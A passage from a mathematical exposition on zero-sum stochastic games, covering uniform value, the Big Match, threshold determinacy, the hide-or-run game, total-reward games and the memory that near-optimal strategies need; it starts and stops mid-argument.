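This gives a second proof that $v_n$ converges to the value. It also shows that each Maximizer strategy's guarantee is the limit of that strategy's guarantees under longer and longer deadlines. Compactness fails in the pick-a-number game because the Minimizer's strategies "pick 1", "pick 2", "pick 3" and so on have no subsequence that converges to a strategy.

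### Long-run averages and the uniform value

With finite branching, one Maximizer strategy is good for all sufficiently long reachability games, and one Minimizer strategy is good for games of every length. The proofs rely on the probability of having reached the target never decreasing over time, whereas averages can go up and down.

Suppose the Maximizer receives a payoff in every round that depends on the state and the actions. Let $a_n$ be the value of the $n$-round game whose payoff is the average over the rounds. In the $\lambda$-discounted game, the payoff in round $t$ has weight $\lambda(1-\lambda)^{t-1}$, so the players are patient when $\lambda$ is small.

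Finite branching is not enough to make $a_n$ converge. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* gives an example with countably many states in which no player has any choice and every state has one successor. From round $n^n$ until just before round $(n+1)^{n+1}$, the payoff is 1 if $n$ is odd and 0 if $n$ is even. The average payoff is above 0.96 at the end of the block for $n = 9$ and below 0.04 at the end of the next block. As $n$ grows, the averages at the ends of the blocks alternate between values ever closer to 1 and 0. If the payoff of the infinite game is the limit inferior of the averages, the game has value 0, but this value does not predict the average payoff over a given number of rounds.

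With finitely many states and actions, $a_n$ does converge. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that $a_n$ and the discounted values have the same limit. Renault explains their method in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019). Finitely many polynomial inequalities describe the discounted values and optimal strategies, so for small $\lambda$ the discounted value is a power series in some root of $\lambda$. For example, if the Maximizer wins when exactly one side says "Stop", and a win pays 1 in every round from then on, the game's discounted value is $1/(1+\sqrt{\lambda})$, which tends to 1 as $\lambda \to 0$.

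Even so, the players might need a different strategy for each length $n$. A number $v$ is the uniform value if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there are a length $n_0$ and a strategy for each side such that, in every game of at least $n_0$ rounds, the Maximizer's strategy secures an average of at least $v - \varepsilon$ and the Minimizer's concedes at most $v + \varepsilon$. Writing $\gamma_n(\sigma,\pi)$ for the expected average over $n$ rounds, this means that

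$$\sup_\sigma \liminf_{n\to\infty} \inf_\pi \gamma_n(\sigma,\pi) = v = \inf_\pi \limsup_{n\to\infty} \sup_\sigma \gamma_n(\sigma,\pi).$$

The players now choose their strategies before they know the length of the game. In the definition of $a_n$ they choose afterwards.

The Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957, shows how much harder this can be. In each round the Minimizer picks left or right while the Maximizer either waits or stops:

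| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |
| Wait | 0 in this round | 1 in this round |

For every $n$ the value $a_n$ is 1/2. The Minimizer can hold the average to 1/2 at every length by tossing a fair coin in each round. The Maximizer's optimal strategy for a known length is to stop with probability $1/(k+1)$ when $k$ rounds remain, so a Maximizer who doesn't know $k$ can't use it.

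A Maximizer whose probability of stopping depends only on the round number cannot guarantee any fixed positive average in all long games. If this Maximizer is certain to stop eventually, the Minimizer can pick right in every round, and the average tends to 0. Otherwise, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a round after which the Maximizer stops with probability less than $\varepsilon$. The Minimizer can then pick right until that round and left from then on, which keeps the long-run average at most $\varepsilon$.

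In 1968, David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a strategy for the Maximizer that uses the Minimizer's past moves. Let $m$ be the number of times the Minimizer has picked right minus the number of times they have picked left, and fix a positive whole number $M$. The Maximizer stops with probability $1/(m+M+1)^2$. After many rights, the Maximizer has collected good payoffs and has little reason to stop. After many lefts, the payoffs have been poor and the Maximizer becomes more willing to stop, because stopping when the Minimizer picks left gives a payoff of 1 forever.

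Renault proves that this strategy secures an average of at least

$$\frac{M}{2(M+1)} - \frac{M}{2n}$$

in the game of $n$ rounds, for every $n$. With $M = 9$ this is $0.45 - 4.5/n$. The proof counts an unfinished game as worth 1/2 and shows that the expected worth never falls below $g(M) = M/(2(M+1))$. If the Minimizer picks left and the game goes on, the Maximizer continues as though $M$ were one smaller, and after a right as though it were one larger. The stopping probability fits both cases exactly:

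$$\frac{1}{(M+1)^2} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{(M+1)^2}\Big)\,g(M-1) = g(M) = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{(M+1)^2}\Big)\,g(M+1).$$

Mertens and Neyman proved that a uniform value exists when the sets of states and actions are finite. In their strategy, the Maximizer plays each round as in a discounted game whose discount rate $\lambda$ changes over time. The Maximizer lowers $\lambda$ when payoffs are higher than expected, becoming more patient, and raises it when they are disappointing, looking for quick gains. The discounted value at the current state and rate, minus a small correction, is then a submartingale, as the running promises were in Martin's proof. This works only if the discounted values change slowly enough with $\lambda$, which follows from Bewley and Kohlberg's power series.

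Martin's theorem gives finite games a value when the payoff is the limit inferior of the averages. A near-optimal strategy for that payoff ensures good averages eventually, but perhaps later against some replies than against others. Mertens and Neyman's strategies ensure them from some length $n_0$ onward, with the same $n_0$ for every reply. These strategies are also near-optimal for the limit inferior and for all sufficiently patient discounted games. *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (2014) notes that they remain near-optimal for any weights that decrease over time, provided the first weight is small enough. *Constant Payoff Property in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with a Finite Horizon* (2024) points out that if both sides play this way in a long game, the expected average is already close to the value after the first tenth of the game, or after any other fixed fraction.

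The error $\varepsilon$ is necessary even with a single player. Renault describes a game in which the best plan, when the length is known, is to alternate between two states and leave them three or four rounds before the end, so no single strategy is exactly optimal for all long lengths.

The finiteness of the action sets also matters. *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value* (2013) presents a game with infinite but compact action sets in which $a_n$ and the discounted values do not converge to a common limit. *Definable zero-sum stochastic games* (2013) notes that some games have no uniform value even though both sequences converge.

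## Having a value and having a winner at an exact threshold

When a game has a value, each side can secure it to within any positive error. A stricter goal is to meet a threshold with no error, for example to ensure that the play reaches the target with probability at least 1/2, or with probability 1. A game that has a value may have no winner for such a threshold.

### One strategy against every reply

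Let $E$ be an objective, $s$ a start state and $c$ a threshold between 0 and 1. The Maximizer wins at the threshold "at least $c$" if some strategy $\sigma$ gives $P_{s,\sigma,\pi}(E) \ge c$ against every Minimizer strategy $\pi$. The Minimizer wins if some $\pi$ gives $P_{s,\sigma,\pi}(E) < c$ against every $\sigma$. For the threshold "more than $c$", the Maximizer needs a probability above $c$ and the Minimizer needs one of at most $c$. At most one player can win. If one does, the game has threshold determinacy, which many papers call strong determinacy.

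Threshold determinacy is an exchange of quantifiers. If the Minimizer has no winning strategy, then for every $\pi$ the Maximizer has an answer that reaches the threshold, but the answer may depend on $\pi$. Threshold determinacy means that one strategy can then replace all these answers:

$$\forall \pi\, \exists \sigma:\ P_{s,\sigma,\pi}(E) \ge c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \exists \sigma\, \forall \pi:\ P_{s,\sigma,\pi}(E) \ge c.$$

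Brožek explains that if every threshold has a winner, the game has a value. If the Maximizer wins at $c$, the lower value is at least $c$, and if the Minimizer wins at $c$, the upper value is at most $c$, so a threshold strictly between the two values would have no winner. Conversely, suppose the game has value $v$. If $c < v$, the Maximizer wins with any strategy that comes within $(v-c)/2$ of the value. If $c > v$, the Minimizer wins in the same way, so only the threshold $c = v$ can lack a winner.

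At that threshold, near-optimal strategies are not enough. In *Beyond Optimality*, Asadi, Brice and Henzinger (2026) call a strategy hyperoptimal if it does strictly better than the value against every reply, even though some replies may bring the result arbitrarily close to the value.

| Threshold | The Maximizer wins with | The Minimizer wins with |
|---|---|---|
| At least $v$ | an optimal strategy | a hyperoptimal strategy |
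| More than $v$ | a hyperoptimal strategy | an optimal strategy |

If both sides have optimal strategies, the Maximizer wins when the threshold is "at least $v$" and the Minimizer wins when it is "more than $v$". It is possible for neither side to win at one of these thresholds only if one side has no optimal strategy. The other side then needs a hyperoptimal strategy to win, and it may not have one.

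### A coin toss between two unattainable values

Brázdil and colleagues give a turn-based reachability game with a value but no winner. A fair coin decides which half of the game the sides play. In one half the Maximizer picks a whole number $i$, and the play then reaches the target with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$. In the other half the Minimizer picks a whole number $j$, and the play reaches the target with probability $2^{-j}$. The first half has value 1 and the second has value 0, but no choice attains either. If the sides pick $i$ and $j$, the total probability of reaching the target is

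$$\tfrac12\,(1 - 2^{-i}) + \tfrac12\, 2^{-j} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(2^{-j} - 2^{-i}).$$

By picking a large number, the Maximizer can guarantee a probability of almost 1/2, and the Minimizer can hold it to barely more than 1/2, so the value is 1/2. But the probability is above 1/2 if $i > j$ and below 1/2 if $i < j$. At the threshold 1/2, the sides are therefore playing Wald's game, in which the larger number wins. Each side picks in its own half of the game, so neither sees the other's number before choosing.

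Randomising does not help. Whatever the Maximizer does, the play in the Maximizer's half misses the target with some probability $\delta > 0$. A Minimizer who knows $\delta$ can bring the total below 1/2 by picking $j$ so large that $2^{-j} < \delta$. By the same argument, every Minimizer strategy has a reply that brings the total above 1/2. So neither side wins at "at least 1/2" or at "more than 1/2". Wald's original game has a gap of 1 because the player who names the larger number wins everything. Here the advantage of naming a larger number shrinks towards 0 as both numbers grow, so the lower and upper values are equal.

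For every $c$ strictly between 0 and 1, if the coin instead leads to the Maximizer's half with probability $c$, the same argument gives a game with value $c$ and no winner at threshold $c$.

### Finite branching gives reachability games a winner

If every state in a turn-based reachability game has finitely many successors, then at every threshold one of the players wins. Brázdil and colleagues' proof needs to cover only thresholds equal to the value $v$ of the start state. If the threshold is "more than $v$", the Minimizer wins, because finite branching gives the Minimizer an optimal strategy. If it is "at least 0", the Maximizer wins trivially. For "at least $v$" with $v > 0$, the proof must show that the Maximizer has an optimal strategy if the Minimizer has no hyperoptimal one. We may assume that a play that reaches the target stays there.

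Call a state good if the Minimizer has no hyperoptimal strategy from it. Call an arrow optimal if it leaves a chance state or joins two states of equal value. Good states have three properties:

- From a good Maximizer state, some optimal arrow leads to a good state. Otherwise every move would either lower the value or lead to a state where the Minimizer has a hyperoptimal strategy.
- From a good Minimizer state, every optimal arrow leads to a good state. Otherwise the Minimizer could move to a state of equal value that is not good and hold the Maximizer below the value from there.
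- From a good chance state, every arrow leads to a good state. Otherwise the Minimizer could do strictly better than the value at one successor and no worse at the others.

A state can have value 1 even though no Maximizer strategy wins with probability 1. This happens in Brožek's game of stages, where stopping at stage $i$ wins with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$. The Minimizer therefore wins at the threshold "at least 1" despite having no moves. Kiefer and colleagues add a Minimizer state with two successors, the first of these stages and the target. Both successors have value 1, so both moves are optimal for the Minimizer. But only the move to the first stage wins at "at least 1", so an optimal strategy can lose at a threshold where another strategy wins.

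We now form a reduced game from the good states and the optimal arrows between them. Every state in this game still has a successor, by the three properties and finite branching. The rest of the proof has three steps.

The values stay the same in the reduced game. The Minimizer's optimal strategy uses only optimal arrows, so it is still available and no value can rise. Suppose the value of some good state $u$ fell. In the original game, the Minimizer could then play optimally for the reduced game as long as the Maximizer stays in it. If the Maximizer leaves, the move either lowers the value or leads to a state that is not good, and the Minimizer can switch to an optimal or hyperoptimal strategy. In every case the Maximizer gets strictly less than the original value of $u$, which contradicts the assumption that $u$ is good.

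*The Maximizer attains $v$ in the reduced game.* By the time bound from the previous section, for each state $u$ of positive value the Maximizer has a strategy that reaches the target within some number $n_u$ of steps with probability more than half the value of $u$. The Maximizer plays in successive blocks, using in each block the strategy for the state in which it begins. Only finitely many states are possible at the start of a block, so its length can be set to the largest of their $n_u$.

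Let $p_k$ be the probability that the play has reached the target by the end of block $k$. The players' moves in the reduced game never change the value, and chance moves preserve it on average, so the expected value of the current state is always $v$. Plays that have arrived contribute $p_k$ to this expectation, and the others contribute $v - p_k$. The next block turns at least half of that remainder into arrivals:

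$$p_{k+1} \ge p_k + \tfrac12 (v - p_k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_k \ge (1 - 2^{-k})\,v.$$

For example, if $v = 0.8$, the probabilities are at least 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and so on. The play therefore eventually reaches the target with probability at least $v$.

The strategy carries over to the original game. Only the Minimizer can force the play to leave the reduced game, by moving from a state $r$ to a state $r'$ of higher value. The Maximizer then switches to a strategy that guarantees the value of $r'$ minus half the increase. This is more than the value of $r$, so the Maximizer still wins for the threshold "at least $v$".

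In the coin game, the proof fails at its first step. The Minimizer's number-picking state has value 0, but all its successors have positive values, so no optimal arrow leaves it. In a reachability game, only the Minimizer's half needs infinite branching. The Maximizer could walk through Brožek's stages instead of picking a number, but a Minimizer who walked through similar stages could keep the play from reaching the target by walking forever.

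Brožek found another condition that guarantees a winner at every threshold in a reachability game, with no limit on branching. It requires that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the states take only finitely many different values above $\varepsilon$. The Maximizer then has an optimal strategy from every state. The coin game violates the condition because its values $1 - 2^{-i}$ accumulate at 1. Brožek also conjectured that a turn-based game has a winner at every threshold whenever one of the players has an optimal strategy from every state, but left this open even for reachability.

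### The failure returns with a Büchi objective

Kiefer and colleagues (2017) rebuild the coin game so that every state has finitely many successors. The objective is now Büchi, meaning that the Maximizer wins if the play visits marked states infinitely often.

A fair coin again decides which half of the game is played. In the Maximizer's half, the Maximizer walks through Brožek's stages, which are unmarked, and the target is a marked state that the play never leaves. In the Minimizer's half, the Minimizer walks through a similar sequence of stages. If the Minimizer leaves at stage $j$, the Maximizer wins with probability $2^{-j}$. These stages are marked, so if the Minimizer never leaves, the play visits marked states forever and the Maximizer wins.

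The Minimizer can thus delay as long as they like but not forever, which amounts to picking a whole number. This is the same choice as in the infinitely branching game, although at most two arrows leave each stage. The value is 1/2, and by the earlier argument neither side wins at "at least 1/2" or at "more than 1/2". Coins with other biases give the same failure at every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, and swapping the two sides gives the same failure for co-Büchi objectives.

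The example needs infinitely many states. *Optimal Strategies in Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Tail Winning Conditions* (2008) proves that in finite turn-based games, both players have optimal strategies for every tail objective, meaning one that does not depend on any finite beginning of the play. Büchi objectives are tail objectives, so a finite turn-based Büchi game has a winner at every threshold.

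### Which thresholds always have a winner

Kiefer and colleagues collect the results for turn-based games with countably many states in a table, where $c$ is any number strictly between 0 and 1. "Memoryless" means that the winner always has a winning strategy that uses neither memory nor randomness. In the other cells marked "always", the winner needs infinite memory in some games.

| Branching | Objective | More than 0 | More than $c$ | At least $c$ | Probability 1 |
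|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Reachability | Always, memoryless | Always, memoryless | Always | Always, memoryless |
| Finite | Büchi | Always | Not always | Not always | Always, memoryless |
| Finite | Any Borel objective | Always | Not always | Not always | Always |
| Infinite | Reachability | Always, memoryless | Not always | Not always | Always |
| Infinite | Büchi, or any Borel objective | Always | Not always | Not always | Always |

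The results for safety and co-Büchi objectives follow by swapping the players' roles. For example, in an almost-sure Büchi game, the Maximizer tries to visit marked states infinitely often with probability 1. The Minimizer tries to prevent this, which means achieving the co-Büchi objective with positive probability.

Finite branching makes a difference only in the two middle columns of the reachability rows. At the two ends, positive probability and probability 1, one side always has a winning strategy, however many successors the states have. To reach the target with positive probability, the Maximizer needs only one finite path that could occur, so we can treat the random choices as the Maximizer's own. This gives a game without chance, in which one side has a winning strategy. The general case at probability 1 needs a longer proof.

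### Why probability 1 always has a winner

Kiefer and colleagues proved that in every turn-based game with countably many states and a Borel objective, either the Maximizer has a strategy that achieves the objective with probability 1 against every reply, or the Minimizer has a strategy that keeps the probability below 1 against every reply. This settles a question that Gimbert and Florian Horn left open after proving the result for finite games with tail objectives.

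The first step of the proof is to include the whole history in each state. There are still only countably many states, and what the Maximizer must do from then on depends only on the current state.

A Maximizer who wants to win with probability 1 must never risk entering a state of value less than 1, so we remove these states and the arrows into them. This may lower the values of other states, because the Maximizer has fewer moves. We then remove the states whose value has fallen below 1, and repeat. A state with no outgoing arrows left counts as lost for the Maximizer.

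In Brožek's game of stages, the first removal takes away all the exits, because their values $1 - 2^{-i}$ are below 1. The stages have value 1 at first, but without exits they no longer lead to the target, so their value falls to 0 and the second removal takes them away. We can add a second sequence of stages, in which leaving at stage $i$ leads to the target with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$ and otherwise to the start of the first sequence. All its exits have value 1 until the first sequence loses its exits, so the second sequence of stages survives one removal longer than the first. We can stack any number of such sequences. A state from which the Maximizer can move to any of them survives every finite round of removals and disappears only in the round after all the finite ones. We therefore need ordinals to number the rounds, and Kiefer and colleagues give an example where this happens even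 with finite branching and no Minimizer.

Since there are only countably many states, the removals eventually stop. Every remaining state then has value 1 in the remaining game.

**The Minimizer wins from every removed state.** The proof is by induction over the rounds. Suppose we removed $s$ in round $\alpha$. Its value in the game at the start of that round was below 1, so by Martin's theorem the Minimizer has a strategy that keeps the Maximizer's probability of winning that game below 1. The Minimizer follows this strategy until the play enters a state removed in an earlier round, and then switches to the strategy for that state. If the play has no chance of entering such a state, the first strategy keeps the probability below 1. Otherwise, with positive probability the play reaches a state from which the Maximizer wins with probability less than 1, so the Maximizer's total probability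 of winning is again below 1.

**The Maximizer wins from every remaining state.** Neither chance nor the Minimizer can move from a remaining state to a removed one, because we would then have removed the first state too. So the Maximizer can keep the play among the remaining states. Each remaining state $s$ has value 1, so the Maximizer has a strategy $\sigma_s$ that wins from $s$ with probability at least 2/3.

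The Maximizer starts with the strategy for the start state and tracks its current guarantee, the lowest probability of winning to which the Minimizer could still hold it after the history so far. If the guarantee falls below 1/3, the Maximizer switches to $\sigma_s$ for the current state $s$. This "reset" brings the guarantee back to at least 2/3.

We first show that resets almost surely stop. Suppose the guarantee has just returned to at least 2/3, and the Minimizer can cause another reset with probability $p$. At the moment of that reset, the guarantee of the old strategy is below 1/3. If the Maximizer had kept the old strategy, the Minimizer could therefore have held the probability of winning to at most

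$$p \cdot \tfrac13 + (1-p) \cdot 1 = 1 - \tfrac23\, p.$$

The old strategy guaranteed at least 2/3, so $p$ is at most 1/2. The probability of at least $k$ resets is then at most $2^{-k}$, so the probability of infinitely many resets is 0. The same argument works if 1/3 and 2/3 are replaced by any $a$ and $b$ with $0 < a < b < 1$, because $p$ is then at most $(1-b)/(1-a)$, which is less than 1.

It remains to show that the Maximizer wins after the last reset. By Lévy's zero-one law, as one observes more of a random process, the conditional probability of an event almost surely tends to 1 if the event occurs and to 0 if it does not. After the last reset, the Maximizer's guarantee never falls below 1/3, so the conditional probability of winning cannot tend to 0, and the Maximizer almost surely wins. To make this precise, Kiefer and colleagues apply the law separately for each number $k$ to the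 strategy that makes at most $k$ resets, which agrees with the unlimited strategy on plays with exactly $k$ resets.

The proof does not work at the threshold 1/2, because a loss in one part of the game can offset a gain in another. No such offset is possible at probability 1, where any positive chance of losing defeats the Maximizer. The winner of the coin game depends on whether the Maximizer's shortfall in one half is smaller than the Minimizer's shortfall in the other, and either can be smaller.

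### The hide-or-run game

With simultaneous moves, a game with one undecided state and two actions for each side already has a value that the Maximizer cannot attain. A runner (the Maximizer) hides behind a bush and wants to get home without being hit by the Minimizer's only snowball. In each round the runner hides or runs, while the Minimizer waits or throws:

| | Wait | Throw |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | Play another round | The snowball misses, and the runner gets home |
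| Run | The runner gets home | The snowball hits the runner |

If the runner hides forever and the Minimizer never throws, the runner never gets home and loses.

The runner can guarantee a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ by running with probability $\varepsilon$ in every round. The Minimizer has one snowball and must throw it without seeing whether the runner is about to run, so it hits with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If the Minimizer never throws, the runner almost surely runs at some point and gets home. Kiefer and colleagues calculate the result against a Minimizer who throws with a fixed probability $x$ in each round. The snowball hits with probability

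$$\frac{x\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + x(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which is largest at $x = 1$, where it equals $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, throwing at once hits with probability 0.1, and throwing with probability 0.1 in each round hits with probability about 0.053. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as the runner likes, the value is 1.

No strategy guarantees probability 1. If the runner never runs, the Minimizer waits forever. Otherwise there is a first round in which the runner runs with positive probability, and the Minimizer can wait until that round to throw.

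This reply depends on the runner's strategy, but one Minimizer strategy also keeps every runner below 1. Number the rounds 0, 1, 2, … and let the Minimizer throw in round $n$ with probability $2^{-n-2}$, as Asadi and colleagues suggest. A runner who runs in any round with positive probability risks a hit, because the Minimizer may throw in that very round. A runner who never runs loses if the Minimizer never throws, which happens with probability

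$$\prod_{n=0}^{\infty} \big(1 - 2^{-n-2}\big) \approx 0.578.$$

The runner can still get as close to 1 as they like by hiding long enough before running. If the runner first runs in round 10, for instance, the snowball hits with probability less than 1/4000. The Minimizer's strategy is therefore hyperoptimal.

The throwing probabilities must stay positive but have a finite sum. If the Minimizer stopped throwing after some round, the runner could hide until then and get home safely. If the Minimizer threw with probability $1/(n+2)$ in round $n$, the probability of no throw in the first $N$ rounds would be $1/(N+1)$. This tends to 0, so a runner who hid forever would almost surely get home.

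*How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* gives a simpler strategy, in which the Minimizer secretly tosses a coin before the game. If it lands heads, the Minimizer never throws. If it lands tails, the Minimizer throws with probability 1/2 in every round. Hiding forever loses after heads, and running risks a hit after tails. By Kuhn's theorem, there is an equivalent strategy that randomises round by round. The longer the Minimizer goes without throwing, the less likely it is that the coin landed tails, so the probability of a throw falls from 1/4 in the first round to 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on.

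In *Concurrent Reachability Games* (1998), Luca de Alfaro, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman distinguish three kinds of certainty. The Maximizer wins surely if every play under some strategy reaches the target, almost surely if some strategy reaches it with probability 1 against every reply, and limit-surely if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some strategy reaches it with probability more than $1 - \varepsilon$ against every reply. If two players toss coins repeatedly and the Maximizer wins once they match, the Maximizer can win almost surely with a fair coin but not surely, because the coins might never match. The runner in the hide-or-run game wins limit-surely but not almost surely.

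De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman also proved that every finite simultaneous-move reachability game has a winner at probability 1. Either the Maximizer wins almost surely, or the Minimizer has a single strategy that keeps the probability of reaching the target below 1 against every Maximizer strategy. *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides* (2008) proves a similar result for finite games in which neither player sees everything.

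### A finite game with no winner at 1/2

At other thresholds, even a finite simultaneous-move game may have no winner. Asadi and colleagues change one outcome of the hide-or-run game by making the snowball explosive. If the Minimizer throws while the runner is hiding, the runner now gets home with probability only 1/2. (They write this as a payoff halfway between winning and losing, which gives the same expectations.)

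The value is 1/2. If the Minimizer throws at once, the runner gets home with probability at most 1/2. A runner who runs with probability $\varepsilon$ in every round gets home with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)/2$. But the runner has no optimal strategy. A runner who never runs never gets home if the Minimizer never throws. Against any other strategy, the Minimizer can wait for the first round in which the runner runs with some probability $p > 0$ and throw then, so the runner gets home with probability $(1-p)/2$, which is less than 1/2.

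The Minimizer has no hyperoptimal strategy either. Let $q_n$ be the probability that the Minimizer throws in round $n$ if the game is still going. If every $q_n$ is above 1/2, a runner who hides forever almost surely faces a throw and gets home with probability 1/2. If some $q_n$ is at most 1/2, the runner can hide until round $n$ and then run. The runner then gets home with probability 1/2 if the Minimizer throws before round $n$, and with probability at least $1 - q_n \ge 1/2$ if the game reaches round $n$. In both cases the Minimizer fails to hold the runner below 1/2, so neither side wins at the threshold "at least 1/2".

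The secret coin worked in the original game because it chose between two optimal strategies. Never throwing was optimal there because the value was 1, so no Minimizer strategy could do worse. With an explosive snowball, never throwing lets the runner get home with probability 1, twice the value, so the Minimizer can no longer safely mix it in. Asadi and colleagues show that the same pattern holds in all finite games where the Minimizer wants to avoid a target. If the Minimizer has any hyperoptimal strategy, one can be built from two memoryless optimal strategies by secretly tossing a fair coin for each state before the game to decide which of the two to follow there.

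In the explosive snowball, the Minimizer has an optimal strategy from every state, yet the threshold 1/2 has no winner. The game therefore disproves the simultaneous-move counterpart of Brožek's conjecture. It does not refute the conjecture itself, which concerns turn-based games.

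## Restricted strategies and other payoffs that remove the value

Every value so far has been defined by a supremum and an infimum over all strategies, including those that remember the whole history. A real controller may have little memory or be unable to randomise, and even if the supremum and infimum can be exchanged over all strategies, they may not be exchangeable over a smaller set.

Suppose the Maximizer may use only strategies from a set $C$ and the Minimizer only those from a set $D$. The lower and upper values become

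$$\sup_{\sigma\in C}\inf_{\pi\in D} E_{s,\sigma,\pi}(f) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \inf_{\pi\in D}\sup_{\sigma\in C} E_{s,\sigma,\pi}(f).$$

Restricting the Maximizer's strategies can only reduce the lower and upper values, and restricting the Minimizer's can only increase them. These effects rarely cancel when both players are restricted. The player who replies faces only one known strategy, and a simple reply is often as good as any. The player who commits has to prepare for every reply, so the restriction does more harm. Restricting both players therefore tends to reduce the lower value, where the Maximizer commits, and increase the upper value, where the Minimizer commits. In matching pennies, banning randomisation changes the lower value from 1/2 to 0 and the upper value from 1/2 to 1.

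The restricted game still has value $v$ if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, Maximizer has a strategy in $C$ that guarantees at least $v - \varepsilon$ against all replies and Minimizer has a strategy in $D$ that concedes at most $v + \varepsilon$. Without such near-optimal strategies, the restricted game may have a different value or none. For example, the safety game in which a lone Maximizer repeatedly picks a number has value 1, but its value in memoryless strategies is 0.

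### Expected total reward

Brázdil, Kučera and Novotný (2012), in *Determinacy in Stochastic Games with Unbounded Payoff Functions*, studied turn-based games with countably many states, where each state has a nonnegative reward. The payoff is the sum of the rewards of all states visited. If every state before the end has reward 1, the payoff is the length of the game. Reachability is the case where only the target has a reward, which the Maximizer collects once.

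The sum can be arbitrarily large or infinite, so Martin's theorem, which needs a bounded payoff, does not apply directly. Capping the payoff does not solve this, because it can change the value. Suppose the Minimizer picks a positive whole number $n$, and chance then pays $n$ with probability $1/n$ and nothing otherwise. The expected payoff is 1 for every $n$, so the value is 1. If we cap the payoff at $k$, the expected payoff is $k/n$ whenever $n \ge k$. The Minimizer can make this arbitrarily small by picking a large enough $n$, so every capped game has value 0.

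Total-reward games nevertheless have a value. Brázdil and colleagues prove this by adapting the least-fixed-point proof for reachability. The one-step operator adds the reward of the current state, and the functions it acts on may take the value $\infty$. Because rewards are nonnegative, the expected total reward is the limit of the expected total over the first $n$ steps, so a bound that holds for every $n$ also holds for the limit.

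The value stays the same if both sides use only pure strategies, as long as they can remember the history. The Maximizer has a near-optimal strategy that counts down through the ordinals. To define it, we apply the one-step operator repeatedly to the zero function, through infinite ordinals if necessary, until the function in some round $\alpha$ equals the game's value at the start state. The Maximizer starts a counter at $\alpha$. At every step, the Maximizer lowers the counter and moves to a successor that nearly maximizes the function from the round now on the counter. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the counter reaches 0 after finitely many steps. By then the Maximizer has collected an expected payoff of at least the value minus $\varepsilon$.

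In the game where the Minimizer picks the length of the chain that leads to the target, the countdown starts at $\omega + 1$, where $\omega$ is the first ordinal after all the whole numbers. It falls to $\omega$ when the Minimizer picks a length, and then to a whole number large enough for that length. The Maximizer therefore gets a deadline only after the Minimizer has moved.

An exactly optimal strategy may have to randomise. If the Maximizer can pick any positive integer $n$ and receive $2^n$, the value is infinite. Every pure choice gives a finite reward, but picking $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$ gives an expected reward of $1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots = \infty$.

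### No value in memoryless strategies

The same paper contains a reachability game with a value but no value in memoryless strategies. In simplified form, the play goes back and forth between two states. In the first, the Maximizer picks a whole number $i \ge 1$, and the play falls into a losing state with probability $a = 2^{-i}$ and otherwise moves to the second state. There the Minimizer picks $j \ge 1$, and the play reaches the target with probability $b = 2^{-j}$ and otherwise returns to the first state. If both sides always pick the same numbers, the play reaches the target with probability

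$$\frac{(1-a)\,b}{a + b - ab}.$$

With $i = j = 3$ the probability is 7/15. A Minimizer who knows that $i = 3$ can pick $j = 10$ and reduce it to 7/1031, less than 0.01. A Maximizer who knows that $j = 3$ can pick $i = 10$ and raise it to 1023/1031, more than 0.99. With larger numbers, the player who replies can bring the probability as close to 0 or 1 as they like. Randomising does not help, because randomised memoryless strategies also produce fixed positive numbers $a$ and $b$. The lower value in memoryless strategies is therefore 0 and the upper value is 1.

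With memory, the value is 0, because the Minimizer can pick a larger number on each visit so that the probabilities of reaching the target add up to less than $\varepsilon$. The restriction to memoryless strategies leaves the lower value at 0 but raises the upper value to 1.

The compactness hypothesis fails, as in Wald's game. If each side secretly drew a memoryless strategy before the game, the payoff would become linear, but the opponent could still pick a number large enough to beat almost all of the draws. In the original version, only one state has infinitely many successors, and it belongs to the Minimizer. The Maximizer picks a number by walking along a chain.

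If every Minimizer state has finitely many successors, total-reward games have the same value whether the players may use all strategies, only pure ones, only memoryless ones, or only pure memoryless ones. As in reachability games, the Minimizer can always move to a successor with the smallest value, but the Maximizer cannot rely on moving to one with the largest.

Brázdil and colleagues solve this problem by discounting. They find a number $n$ of steps in which the Maximizer can collect nearly the whole value, then multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\lambda^t$, with $\lambda$ so close to 1 that rewards in the first $n$ steps shrink very little. Delaying a reward now makes it smaller, and rewards in the distant future add little to the total. A memoryless strategy that always moves to a nearly best successor in the discounted game is therefore near-optimal there. It earns at least as much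 without the discount, so it is also near-optimal in the original game.

The 2012 paper left open whether the Maximizer needs memory for near-optimal play if the Minimizer's branching is infinite. Kiefer and colleagues answered this in 2022 with the reachability game described earlier. The Maximizer can win that game with probability 1, but no strategy limited to a step counter and finite memory guarantees a positive probability of winning.

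### The memory that near-optimal play needs

If the Minimizer has only finitely many actions in each state, then for several objectives the Maximizer can play near-optimally with a modest amount of memory. The table gives the amount that always suffices in games with countably many states, simultaneous moves and finitely many actions for each side.

| Objective | One strategy must be good from | Memory |
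|---|---|---|
| Reachability | one start state | None |
| Reachability | every start state | One bit |
| Transience | every start state | None |
| Büchi and transience together | every start state | One bit |
| Büchi | every start state | A step counter and one bit |

In their 2024 paper, Kiefer and colleagues derive the Büchi result from the one for the combined objective by adding the number of steps taken so far to the state. No state can then recur, so every play is transient and one bit of memory is enough. In the original game, the Maximizer has to keep the step number in memory, using a step counter. These bounds do not carry over to games where the Minimizer has infinitely many actions.

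The Bad Match, a finite game that Maitra and Sudderth discussed in 1996, shows why a Büchi objective needs both kinds of memory. In each round both sides choose 0 or 1:

| | Minimizer plays 0 | Minimizer plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer plays 0 | Visit a marked state, then play again | Play again |
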